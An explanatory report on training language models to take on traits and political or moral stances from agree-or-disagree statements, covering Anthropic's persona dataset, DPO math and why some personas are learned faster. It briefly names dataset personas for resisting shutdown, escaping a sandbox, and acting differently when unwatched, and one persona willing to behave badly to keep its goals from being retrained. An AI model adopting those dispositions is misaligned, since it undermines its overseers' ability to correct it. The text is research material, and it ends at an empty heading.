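# Training language models to hold personality traits and political or moral stances from agree-or-disagree statements

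## What does training on agree-or-disagree statements involve?

Training on agree-or-disagree statements is a way to give a language model a persona, which is a consistent pattern of answers and behavior that a short description, such as "risk-averse", can capture. Researchers collect first-person sentences that someone with a given trait or belief would endorse, add sentences that the same person would reject, and train the model to answer Yes to the first kind and No to the second. These sentences, called persona statements, may express a trait (a lasting disposition such as agreeableness) or a stance (a position for or against a political or moral claim). Much of the research draws on a collection that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022 for testing models, and several of the method's weaknesses stem from that original purpose.

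### From one item to a trained model

Suppose a model is being trained to have a "risk-averse" persona. It gets the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement that begins "I prefer to play it safe rather than taking bigger risks", and the target answer is Yes. When the same question is followed by "I enjoy taking large risks with investments or decisions", the target answer is No. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) introduces the task with these two statements. The prompt doesn't include the words "risk-averse", so the model can learn the persona only from which statements have Yes as the target answer.

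A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its answer to a persona statement therefore depends on the probabilities it assigns to Yes and No. To compute them, the model condenses the whole prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text internally. In Llama-2-7B, an open Meta model that several of these studies use, the list has 4,096 entries.

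Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, write out the last step. The final layer holds one row of numbers for each token. Multiplying that row with the embedding gives the token's score, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. When only two answers matter, the arithmetic reduces to

log p(Yes | x) − log p(No | x) = (w_Yes − w_No) · g(x)

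where x is the prompt, g(x) its embedding, and w_Yes and w_No the rows for the two answers. A positive result means that the model leans to Yes. The two rows thus draw a flat boundary through the space of embeddings, with the statements that the model endorses on one side of it. Training can shift the boundary, the embeddings, or both. In their opening case study Im and Li train only the final layer, so there only the boundary moves.

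Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes example answers more probable. For the cautious sentence above, the example answer is the single word Yes. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Yes is preferred over No for the cautious sentence, and No over Yes for the reckless one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), whose formula the next section works through, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The same file can be used for both kinds of training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a study of repeated preference training on ordinary dialogues, uses only the preferred answers for SFT and the full pairs for DPO.

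"SFT on persona statements" can also mean training a model to write the statements themselves, as Choi and Li (2024) do in *PICLe*. They join three statements into a string and train the model to make every token more probable, with no question and no Yes or No answer. By default, a string for narcissism may contain both a boast and a modest remark, so the model presumably learns the topic more than either position on it. A variant uses only the statements that fit the persona. Choi and Li then use the fine-tuned model to select good examples for a prompt, which the original model answers.

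They also leave most of the model unchanged by using LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each weight matrix it adjusts, trains two thin matrices whose product is the adjustment. At rank 8, which Choi and Li use, adjusting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Their training took 54.8 seconds for four passes over 700 statements. At that rate, all 99 of their personas need about an hour and a half of training, which partly explains why researchers like the method.

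### The persona dataset

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write the statements, a collection this report calls the persona dataset. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, count 133 personas in the dataset, each with 500 statements to endorse and 500 to reject. Choi and Li used a copy with 99 personas from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

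The statements cover personality traits (agreeableness, neuroticism, psychopathy), political views ("anti-immigration", "believes-in-gun-rights") and religions from Christianity to Taoism. The ethical personas distinguish believers in average utilitarianism, who want the highest well-being per person, from believers in total utilitarianism, who want the largest total. A large share of the statements concerns an AI's attitudes to its own situation, such as "no-shut-down", "desire-to-escape-sandbox" and "believes-it-is-not-being-watched-by-humans". An interest in sports is also included, with a thousand statements like the other personas.

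Anthropic built these questions to measure models. The share of a model's answers to the thousand agreeableness questions that match the key shows how agreeable the model is by its own answers. The same questions can be used for training, because each has a prompt, a right answer and a wrong answer, which together make a complete preference pair. Im and Li used them this way in their work on learning dynamics. They chose them because every persona has the same number of statements and the same question, so they could compare how fast a model learns different personas without differences in format affecting the results.

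If the same collection of statements is used for training and testing, some statements must be held out of training. Choi and Li train on 700 of the 1,000 statements for each persona and test on the other 300, keeping the balance of Yes and No answers. Im and Li give "I would like stable, secure investments with low risk" as an example of an unseen statement that a risk-averse model should agree with.

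That sentence is new to the model, but it is still in-domain because the training data cover its topic, form and style. A question about another subject, a prompt in another language or a request for an essay would be out-of-domain. *TPMM-DPO* trains on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and tests out-of-domain performance on 1,000 examples from a different collection, UltraFeedback. The distinction is especially important for persona statements because a model wrote both the training and held-out sentences from the same instructions. A high score on the held-out sentences therefore rules out rote memorization but shows little else.

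### Reading the answer

Scoring a Yes or No answer can be difficult with some models. Miehling and colleagues take whichever of the two tokens has the higher probability. Choi and Li let the model write, accept spellings such as "YES" or "no", and count anything else as a failure. One older model, GPT-J, could not keep to the format without examples in its prompt. Another, Vicuna, gave the same answer to nearly every statement and scored 50.1%. Because the data is evenly split, a model that always agrees would score about the same. The chat version of Llama-2 matched the answer key 65.5% of the time on average, without training or examples to push it toward any persona.

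A second model usually judges free text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses GPT-4.1-mini to score how strongly a text shows a trait and, separately, whether the text is coherent. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) uses GPT-4 to decide which stance a text supports. That study also had people label 100 texts for each of twelve stances to check whether GPT-4's labels were reliable.

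Miehling and colleagues caution that a judge has its own biases, which are hard to separate from what it is judging, and that a forced Yes or No may poorly reflect what the model would do in open conversation. They used forced answers for most of their measurements and checked a few free-text replies by hand and with GPT-4o.

### Questionnaires and party positions

Psychological questionnaires are a second source of agree-or-disagree statements. They usually offer graded answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) turns questionnaire items into SFT data for three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (36 items), narcissism (40) and psychopathy (64). The target for each item is whichever extreme answer scores higher on the trait, so only two of the graded answers are used.

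Psychologists have tested these items on people, which they have not done with model-written statements. But there are few items, and some need changes before they can be used for training. Lulla and colleagues had to alter some so that half the targets would be "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree"; otherwise a model could have met the targets by agreeing with everything. For OpenAI's models, they also had to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy items because those items broke the company's usage policies.

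Statements for political stances can come from voting advice applications, websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat that ask voters to agree or disagree with a few dozen policy proposals and then compare their answers with those of the parties. The parties' answers serve as the target answers for training. Party manifestos contain far more text, but someone has to split it into separate claims before a model can agree or disagree with them.

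### Faults in the statements

Wrong labels do the most direct damage. Each statement in the persona dataset has a confidence score between 0.5 and 1, which is another model's estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. Miehling and colleagues kept only personas with at least 300 statements in each direction that scored 0.85 or more, and 70 of the 133 passed. A low score does not prove that a label is wrong, but nearly half the personas failed a standard that is not especially strict.

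A few wrong labels in a test make the score less accurate, but in training each one swaps the answers in a preference pair and pushes the model in the wrong direction. *TPMM-DPO* simulates this error by swapping each pair with a chosen probability; at a probability of 1, every label is reversed. Nearly the same thing happened by accident in two of the sets of multiple-choice questions on AI risk that Anthropic released along with the persona statements. The answer keys for those two sets, on seeking power and seeking wealth, are reversed. Someone who notices this in a test result can reverse the score, but a model trained on such a key would learn the opposite persona.

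Some of these risk questions recur ten times or more, and some contain stray text that gives away the intended answer. Duplicates do more harm in training than in testing, because copies can fall on both sides of the split and make held-out results look better than they are. Giveaways are harmful in both uses, because a model can learn to follow the hint and ignore the content. Persona statements are less prone to these errors because they are single sentences with fixed answers.

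It is harder to tell what a set of statements measures. The dataset has separate statements for the "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking" personas. If both sets measured one trait from opposite ends, a model's two scores should add up to about 1. In Miehling and colleagues' results for six models that had not been trained for a persona, the sum is always higher, from 1.05 to 1.38. The smaller excesses are within the noise, but the largest is not. It comes from Llama-3-8B, which scores 0.90 for risk-averse and 0.48 for risk-seeking. Training a model on one set may therefore not teach it the opposite of what the other set would. Each statement is also labeled for only one persona, so no one can tell from the data what else a statement about kindness, for example, might teach.

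Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied activation steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to its internal activity while it runs. They balanced the data so that Yes and No fitted the persona equally often, but steering generally worked better when the fitting answer was Yes. The size of this gap varied considerably between personas. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the result doesn't prove that training has the same bias, but it is a reason to report results for Yes and No items separately.

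Some faults in a question matter only when it is used as a test. For example, a question that every model answers the same way can't distinguish between models, but it does no harm as training data. It may even be among the more useful items for training a persona that gives the opposite answer, because it trains the model to change its usual response.

### Three reasons to do it

How much these faults matter depends on what the trained model is for. Some researchers are studying preference training itself and use a persona, such as Im and Li's risk-averse Llama, only because it is convenient. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) goes further in this direction. It trains on just 80 agreeableness statements, with hand-written answers such as "A truthful reply is yes", and then tests whether the learned preference survives when the answers are reworded. All 80 statements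 fit the persona, so the preferred answer is always to agree. That would be a serious flaw if the aim were to create an agreeable model, but it hardly matters in a study of wording.

Other researchers want a model with a known flaw. They call it a model organism, after the fruit flies and mice of biology, and use it to test whether their methods can detect or explain the flaw. Lulla and colleagues' antisocial models are examples. Training on one-word answers can make such a model harder to study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a model that decides on car purchases and was trained to reply with only yes or no. When asked to explain a decision, it gave no reasons. Investigators had less success uncovering what drove its choices, partly because the training had damaged its ability to converse. A method's failure on a model damaged in this way may reveal little about how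 the method would perform on a normal one.

The remaining aim is to give a model a character or viewpoint that somebody wants. Miehling and colleagues, who work with prompts, want models to be able to represent many value systems instead of one average. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) pursues safety, mainly by training a model to disagree with statements of bad traits. Also training the model to agree with statements of good traits left its resistance to attack about the same and made it less useful on standard benchmarks. The paper suggests, as an interpretation, that rejecting a bad trait is a narrower change inside the model than embracing a good one. A developer with this aim needs more than a matching Yes or No, because users will see the character in long answers and in how the model handles their requests.

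## How does preference training change a model's answers?

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual form of preference training on persona statements, measures each change in a model's answers against the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Its formula is derived from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that takes more compute.

### From rewards to the DPO loss

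In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices are used to train a separate reward model to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Their derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers answer y_w to answer y_l depends only on the difference between their rewards:

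P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Persona statements don't need a human judge because the answer key already specifies whether Yes or No is the preferred answer.

Reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for drift. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model π_ref, and the constant β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, a model could settle on a few answers that the reward model happens to overrate. This problem has an exact solution:

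π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, so that each answer gains or loses exponentially with its reward. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive to estimate for ordinary text. Rafailov and colleagues got rid of it by solving the equation for the reward:

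r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers and drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss, the number that training reduces. For one preference pair it is

m = β ( log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

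loss = −log σ(m)

The reward margin m measures how much more the trained model favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the reference model does, multiplied by β. It is computed from the two models' probabilities alone, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the method much simpler to implement than RLHF. In the original tests, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the best reinforcement learning setting.

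### A worked example

Take a cautious statement from the "risk-averse" persona, for which Yes is the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model gives Yes a probability of 0.30 and No 0.60, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some steps the trained model gives Yes 0.60 and No 0.30. Yes has doubled and No has halved, so with β = 0.1

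m = 0.1 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.1 × 1.386 ≈ 0.139

and the loss is about 0.626. The model has changed its answer from No to Yes, yet the loss has fallen by only a tenth. To bring it down to 0.1, the model would have to favor Yes over No by about three billion to one. The same change in probabilities would give a loss of 0.223 with β = 1. With β = 0.01, the value that Im and Li use when they train all of Llama-2-7B, it would give 0.686. A DPO loss therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know β.

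A positive margin doesn't guarantee the right answer either. If training had moved Yes only to 0.35 and No to 0.55, the margin would be 0.024 and the model would still answer No. In their paper on generalization, Im and Li count any statement with a positive margin as learned, so by "correct" they mean that the model has moved in the right direction from where it started. The margin also depends only on ratios. Probabilities of 0.06 for Yes and 0.03 for No would give the same loss as 0.60 and 0.30, which allows the likelihood displacement that a later section covers.

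Each pair's contribution to an update is weighted by σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.465 after the change in the example. The weight shrinks toward 0 as the model separates the two answers, and rises above 0.5 if the margin turns negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight. But the weight also makes wrong labels more harmful. As a model learns from correctly labeled cautious statements, a cautious statement with a reversed label gets a negative margin, which increases its influence on the next update.

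The constant β also restrains the model less than the derivation suggests. For a given statement, the answer key always marks Yes as better than No, and under the Bradley-Terry formula a preference is certain only if the difference in reward is infinite. The loss therefore keeps falling as the probability of No approaches zero, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes this weakness, which Azar and colleagues had pointed out, and their remedy, a squared loss that discourages the log-ratios from moving far from the reference model's. In persona experiments with plain DPO, much of the restraint must come from stopping early, as when Im and Li make a single pass over the data.

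### Why one-word answers make it a sorting task

For a one-word answer, the model's lean toward Yes is, as before, (w_Yes − w_No) · g(x), the difference between the two output rows multiplied by the prompt's embedding. Suppose that training changes only these output rows and leaves the rest of the network frozen. For a statement that the model should endorse, the margin becomes

m = β (Δw_Yes − Δw_No) · g(x)

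where Δ stands for the change since the start of training. The sum that turns scores into probabilities is the same for Yes and No, so it cancels. For a statement that the model should reject, the sign is reversed.

Im and Li show that every update moves the Yes row and the No row by equal and opposite amounts. Training therefore amounts to finding one list of numbers, Δw, the same length as the embedding, to add to the Yes row and subtract from the No row. This is logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting items into two classes. Here the items are the embeddings, and the answer key gives their classes.

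The first update has a simple form. With a learning rate η, it is

Δw = (βη/4) × (average embedding of statements to endorse − average embedding of statements to reject)

So the Yes row starts to move along the line from the average rejected statement to the average endorsed one. The length of that line, called the persona's distinguishability, strongly affects how fast a model learns the persona, as the next section explains.

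Training adds this correction to the model's original lean rather than replacing that lean. In the worked example, the reference model's lean was log(0.30/0.60), or −0.693, and training added 1.386, bringing it to +0.693. If the reference model rejected a statement much more firmly, changing the answer would require a larger correction.

When the rest of the network is frozen, training changes only the output rows for Yes and No. If such a model wrote an essay about investing, the relative probabilities of all other words would be unchanged at every point. A persona can therefore affect free text only through changes deeper in the network, which full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters allow. Im and Li found such changes after full fine-tuning. The embeddings of endorsed and rejected statements had generally moved apart, and each group had become more compact relative to the distance between them.

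### How one training statement changes the answer to another

The model never sees most of the statements that people will later ask it about. Im and Li give an equation for what happens to the margin of a new statement, still assuming that only the output rows change. If m̃ is the new statement's margin and g(x̃) its embedding, then

rate of change of m̃ ∝ (1/N) Σ β² × σ(−m_i) × L_i × [g(x_i) · g(x̃)]

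The sum runs over all N training statements. The factor σ(−m_i) is the weight from before, which is larger for statements the model hasn't yet learned. L_i compares the labels, and is 2 if Yes is preferred to No for both statements, −2 if Yes is preferred for one and No for the other, and 0 if the two pairs of answers have no word in common. The dot product in brackets measures how similar the two embeddings are.

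The unseen cautious statement from the earlier example, about stable, low-risk investments, should have an embedding close to those of the cautious training statements. The preferred answer to these is Yes, so each one moves the model's answer to the new statement toward Yes. The reckless training statements move it toward No, but less strongly, because they resemble the new statement less. On balance, the model moves toward Yes.

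Different persona statements can have similar effects on the model during training, because the model represents them all similarly in some respects. Im and Li compared Llama-2-7B's embeddings of statements from ten personas and found them highly similar on average, even across personas. After they subtracted the part shared by all the embeddings, the similarity between different personas was close to zero. The shared part probably reflects the identical question and the statements' first-person form.

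This shared part is the reason to use equal numbers of Yes and No items. Suppose it adds 9 to every dot product, and attitude to risk adds 1 when two statements are on the same side and subtracts 1 when they are on opposite sides. A cautious training statement then moves a new cautious statement toward Yes by 2 × 10 = 20, and a reckless one moves it toward No by 2 × 8 = 16, for a net movement of 4 toward Yes. The same two training items move a new reckless statement 16 toward Yes and 20 toward No, for a net movement of 4 toward No, so the model is learning to tell cautious and reckless statements apart.

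With three cautious training statements for every reckless one, the new cautious statement moves 60 − 16 = 44 toward Yes, but the new reckless statement also moves toward Yes, by 48 − 20 = 28. The model is mostly learning to agree. The weights σ(−m_i) would eventually correct this, because the reckless items would gain weight as their margins fell. But with a small β the weights stay near one half for a long time, and a short training run may end before they make much difference.

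When the whole network trains, a more general formula replaces this one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) takes it from work by Ren and Sutherland. After one update on a prompt x with answer y, the change in the log-probabilities for another prompt x′ is approximately

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

G is the direction in which the loss changes the scores for the training item, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities for the other prompt. K, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much the same weights affect the scores for both prompts. If training updates only the output rows, K reduces to the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings.

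Similarity before training should be a reasonable guide to which answers will change together. K can change as the network changes, which would make predictions from the untrained model unreliable, but *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland found the relative influence of one example on others to be roughly stable during a language model's fine-tuning.

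### Prompts unlike the training statements

Im and Li also prove a guarantee for new statements. They assume that each persona's embeddings form two clusters on opposite sides of a shared center, and that different personas vary in directions at right angles to one another. Under further conditions on the spread of the clusters and the size of the shared part, they show that all the training margins become positive within a limited time. They then bound the share of new statements whose margin is not positive. For K personas with Q training statements on each side, a simplified version of the bound is

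2KQ² × e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

For one persona with 500 statements on each side, the simplified bound is about 227,000. A share can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no practical assurance about a dataset of this size. It would fall below 1 only with more than five billion statements on each side. Im and Li give a tighter version in an appendix. The proof also assumes that no two personas use the same pair of answers, but the persona dataset uses Yes and No for all of them. The evidence that learning carries over to new statements comes from experiments, in which the margins on held-out statements rose along with those on the training statements.

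Even a much stronger bound would apply only to new statements from the same clusters. The influence equation also describes other prompts, but its dot products may have nothing to do with the persona. For example, balanced training won't change the answer to a German question about pension funds if the question's embedding is at a right angle to the direction that separates cautious from reckless statements. If the embedding points partly along that direction because of the question's tone or length, the answer will change for that reason. The result depends on how the model represented such questions before training, so a developer can't determine it from the training data. Im and Li recommend larger and more varied training sets, so that fewer prompts fall outside them.

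### The same item under SFT and ORPO

The SFT loss is −log p(Yes), which doesn't involve a reference model. For the cautious statement, the loss falls from 1.204 to 0.511 when the probability of Yes rises from 0.30 to 0.60.

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, keeps the SFT loss and adds a term for the rejected answer. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, define the odds of an answer as p/(1 − p), and their full loss is

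−log p(Yes) − λ log σ( log [odds(Yes)/odds(No)] )

The constant λ sets the weight of the added term and was set to 0.2 for Llama-2-7B. In the example, the odds of Yes are initially 0.43 and the odds of No are 1.5. The table compares the three losses on this item, but their absolute sizes are not comparable because each loss has its own scale.

| | SFT | DPO (β = 0.1) | ORPO (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
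| Loss at Yes 0.30, No 0.60 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 1.505 |
| Loss at Yes 0.60, No 0.30 | 0.511 | 0.626 | 0.561 |
| Rejected answer in the loss | no | yes | yes |
| Reference model needed | no | yes | no |

The methods differ more clearly in how they change the scores used to compute the probabilities. At the start of the example, an SFT step raises the score of Yes in proportion to 0.70, lowers the score of No in proportion to 0.60, and lowers the scores of all other tokens in proportion to a combined 0.10. A DPO step raises the score of Yes and lowers the score of No, each in proportion to 0.05, and does not change the scores of other tokens.

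If the reference model already gave Yes a probability of 0.98, SFT would raise the score for Yes by only 0.02, because the probability is already close to 1. DPO would still raise it by 0.05 at first, because it measures progress from the reference model. DPO will therefore make a model agree more firmly with a statement it already agrees with.

Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to address a weakness of SFT. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogue data and found that the rejected replies became more probable too. Good and bad replies to the same message share much of their wording and style, and the SFT loss doesn't penalize the bad ones. One-word answers largely avoid this problem, because if Yes has a probability of 0.60, No can have at most 0.40. DPO directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep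 Learning* (2025) treats as a key difference from SFT, but on a Yes or No item SFT also lowers it as a side effect. SFT still needs equal numbers of Yes and No items, because the shared part of the embeddings carries changes from one statement to the next in the same way.

ORPO also needs less computation than DPO, because it runs one model on the two answers in each pair, while DPO normally runs two models. The difference matters less for persona statements, since one run over the prompt gives the probabilities of both Yes and No, and a developer can compute the reference model's values once and store them. On ordinary dialogues, a reward model scored ORPO's replies higher than DPO's 41.7% of the time for a model with 125 million parameters and 70.9% of the time for one with 1.3 billion. Those figures measure the general quality of replies, so they don't show which method would teach a persona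 better.

### When answers run to many tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A small change in every token of a long answer can therefore add up to a large reward margin. ORPO avoids this by averaging the log-probability over the answer's length, which the standard DPO loss doesn't do.

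The influence between statements also becomes harder to predict. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* derives the equation for this case, in which every token of the new answer interacts with every token of the training answers. Each pair of tokens contributes the similarity of the embeddings at those two positions, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, even if they mean the same thing. Training a model to say "yes" may therefore make "certainly" less likely.

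*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tested preference training on four small models, using 80 agreeableness statements. After training, the models favored the agreeing answer every time when it used the trained wordings. The paper then replaced the answers with new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. On new statements, the models' margins favored agreement only 1.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also trained reward models that score an answer from the embedding of the whole text, and these were right every time.

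The choice of wordings may have made the result more extreme. Half of the rejected answers in training began with "My judgement", and both of the new agreeing answers begin with "My". Training had made that opening less likely, which would make the agreeing answers less likely in the test. This is still an example of the same weakness, since the models had learned more about particular words than about agreement.

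With longer answers, a model can also rank a good essay above a bad one without being likely to write either, because it could write so many others. By contrast, a model that ranks Yes above No will usually say Yes, because few other answers are likely. In an extreme case from the same paper, the model Pythia-1B learned to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. It ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases but never produced a correct route when asked for one.

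## Why are some traits and beliefs learned faster than others?

Im and Li found that a model learns a persona faster in DPO training when the model's embeddings already place the statements to endorse far from the statements to reject, a property called distinguishability. When they trained a model on two personas at once, distinguishability also affected which one it learned faster.

### Five personas from utilitarianism to Buddhism

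Im and Li ranked five personas by their distinguishability in the untrained Llama-2-7B. From lowest to highest, they were:

1. subscribing to average utilitarianism
2. being willing to build an AI with different goals to accomplish a task
3. increasing optionality, which means keeping many options open
4. wanting not to have its memory erased
5. subscribing to Buddhism

They trained on each persona separately, at first changing only the final layer. The loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. They also measured how far the final layer's weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew linearly with the number of training steps, and it grew faster for more distinguishable personas.

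They then trained all the weights for one pass over the data, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The order was similar on both the training statements and held-out ones. It also held for β = 0.001, 0.1 and 1, although at β = 1 the loss swung so widely that they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth. Mistral-7B, an open model from Mistral AI, showed the same pattern.

The ranking probably depends on how much the wording of the two groups differs. Someone who rejects average utilitarianism may use nearly the same vocabulary as someone who accepts it, and disagree only about whether to maximize well-being per person. A statement of Buddhist belief is probably easier to tell from its opposite. But how easily the two groups can be told apart also depends on the model's embeddings, so a developer would have to measure this again for each model.

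### From distance to speed

Let b be the average embedding of the statements to endorse minus the average embedding of the statements to reject, and let D be its length, the distinguishability. The first update to the final layer is, as before, Δw = (βη/4) × b, where η is the learning rate. The average margin on the persona's training statements is then

average margin = (β²η/4) × (b · b) = (β²η/4) × D²

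A larger distance D makes the update bigger and also means that the two groups of statements lie further apart in the direction of the update. For a persona with twice the distance, the first step therefore moves the weights twice as far and increases the margin by four times as much.

This formula does not include the model's initial opinion. Two personas with the same D start with the same average gain, even if the model already agrees with one and firmly rejects the other. So a fast-falling loss is not evidence that the model's answers have changed.

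Some other preference methods start in the same direction as DPO. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) points out that replacing the DPO loss with another function of the margin changes only the weight given to each statement. All the margins are zero at the start, so all the weights are equal and the first step is still along b.

For later steps, Im and Li prove a limit on how far the output rows can have moved after t steps:

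‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6βηtD

Im and Li write the right-hand side as 6β′ηt × d^(Δ−1/2), where d is the number of entries in an embedding. This equals the shorter form above because D = d^Δ and β = β′/√d. The limit holds with high probability if only the final layer trains, the learning rate is small enough, and D is at most √d. The theorem also assumes limits on the average length of the embeddings and on how widely they scatter around their group's average. Im and Li report that Llama-2-7B meets the assumptions about embeddings.

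This theorem gives an upper bound on speed that rises with D, which doesn't prove that the more distinguishable persona will be learned faster. Under the stricter assumptions of the next theorem, the proofs also give a lower bound, and together the bounds put the movement of the Yes row between βηtD/16 and 3βηtD. One persona's D would have to be 48 times another's before the theory alone could guarantee which had moved the weights further, so the evidence for the ranking is mainly experimental.

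Another reason the theorem doesn't cover the experiments on the whole network is that they use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. A persona with a larger gradient therefore doesn't automatically get larger updates, so the theorem didn't predict the similar ranking found in those experiments.

Im and Li also prove that the boundary between Yes and No turns toward a good position, as measured by the cosine similarity between b and the difference of the two output rows. This similarity is 1 when the two point the same way. It is guaranteed to rise at a rate proportional to D for a number of steps inversely proportional to D. They use this result to show that if p percent of the statements lie far enough along b on their correct side, the model should sort at least p percent correctly by the end of those steps.

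No statement can meet the theorem's condition as written. Let S be the cosine similarity that training is guaranteed to reach. The theorem requires the component of a statement's embedding along b to be at least the maximum embedding length divided by S. Since S is below 1, this is longer than any embedding. The condition is this strict because the proof replaces the factor √(1 − S²) with 1. If the factor is kept, the component along b must be at least √(1 − S²)/S of the embedding's length, which is three quarters when S = 0.8. Some statements could meet this condition, but few persona statements are likely to, because so much of each embedding is common to all of them.

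### Training on two personas at once

Developers rarely want a model with only one trait. If the training data contain equal numbers of statements for several personas, the first update is along b̄, the average of their separate b's. Im and Li show that the average gain for persona i is proportional to b̄ · b_i, and define its priority level as

P_i = (b̄ · b_i) / (‖b̄‖ × ‖b_*‖)

where b_* is the longest of the b's. The denominator is the same for every persona in the mixture, so the priority level shows which persona gains more from the update. It can't be used to compare speeds between different mixtures.

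Suppose embeddings had only two entries and persona A had b = (3, 0). Persona B is less distinguishable, with a b of length 1. The table shows the first update for three possible directions of B.

| | B at a right angle to A | B partly along A | B partly against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| b for persona B | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Average, b̄ | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.8, 0.4) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| Gain for A, b̄ · b_A | 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
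| Gain for B, b̄ · b_B | 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Priority level of A | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Priority level of B | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.11 |

Trained alone, A would gain 9 and B would gain 1. If A and B are at right angles, mixing them halves both gains, so A is still learned nine times as fast as B. If B points partly along A, it gains more from the mixture than alone, because training on A's statements also moves the model toward B. If B points partly against A, the first update moves the model away from B. The model can still learn B, since a boundary at (1, 1) would suit both personas. As A's margins grow, weight shifts from A's statements to B's, so B should eventually catch up. With β = 0.01, however, this shift is slow, and a short run may end before B catches up.

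Im and Li tested two pairs of personas on Llama-2-7B. The first pair was a "risk seeking" persona and one that acts as if it wants to help humans but doesn't care about doing so. These two had a large gap in priority, and the loss fell clearly faster for the one with the higher priority. The second pair, a desire to influence the world and belief in Islam, had a small gap, and their losses followed similar paths. Both results held whether they trained the last layer or the whole network.

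The two pairs of personas tested on Mistral-7B shared one persona, which wants to cooperate with different AIs to achieve its goals. Its priority was close to that of a persona with strong aesthetic preferences, and the losses of these two personas stayed very close for most of training. Its priority was far from that of a persona willing to behave badly to keep training from changing its current goals, and the losses of those two moved apart. A persona's progress therefore has to be judged against that of the other personas in the same training data.

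These differences in learning speed matter when a developer combines political, moral and personality statements in one training file. In Im and Li's plots, the statements about agreeableness separate more clearly than those about total utilitarianism. A short training run on both could make a model much more agreeable while barely changing its answers on moral theory. The average score over all statements would hide this, so a developer needs to report each persona separately. Im and Li warn that training may favor certain political views or ideological beliefs in the same way. The priority level does not depend on how important a persona is to the people training the model.

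A developer can predict some of this by running every statement through the untrained model once, which gives all the b's and with them the priority levels. One possible remedy is to change the proportions. If nine tenths of the statements in the right-angle example belonged to B, then b̄ would be (0.3, 0.9) and both personas would gain 0.9. But A's gain would have fallen from 4.5, so A would learn much more slowly. Im and Li propose changing the distribution of examples so that the model's priorities match human ones, but leave the method to future work.

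### Learning the opposite persona

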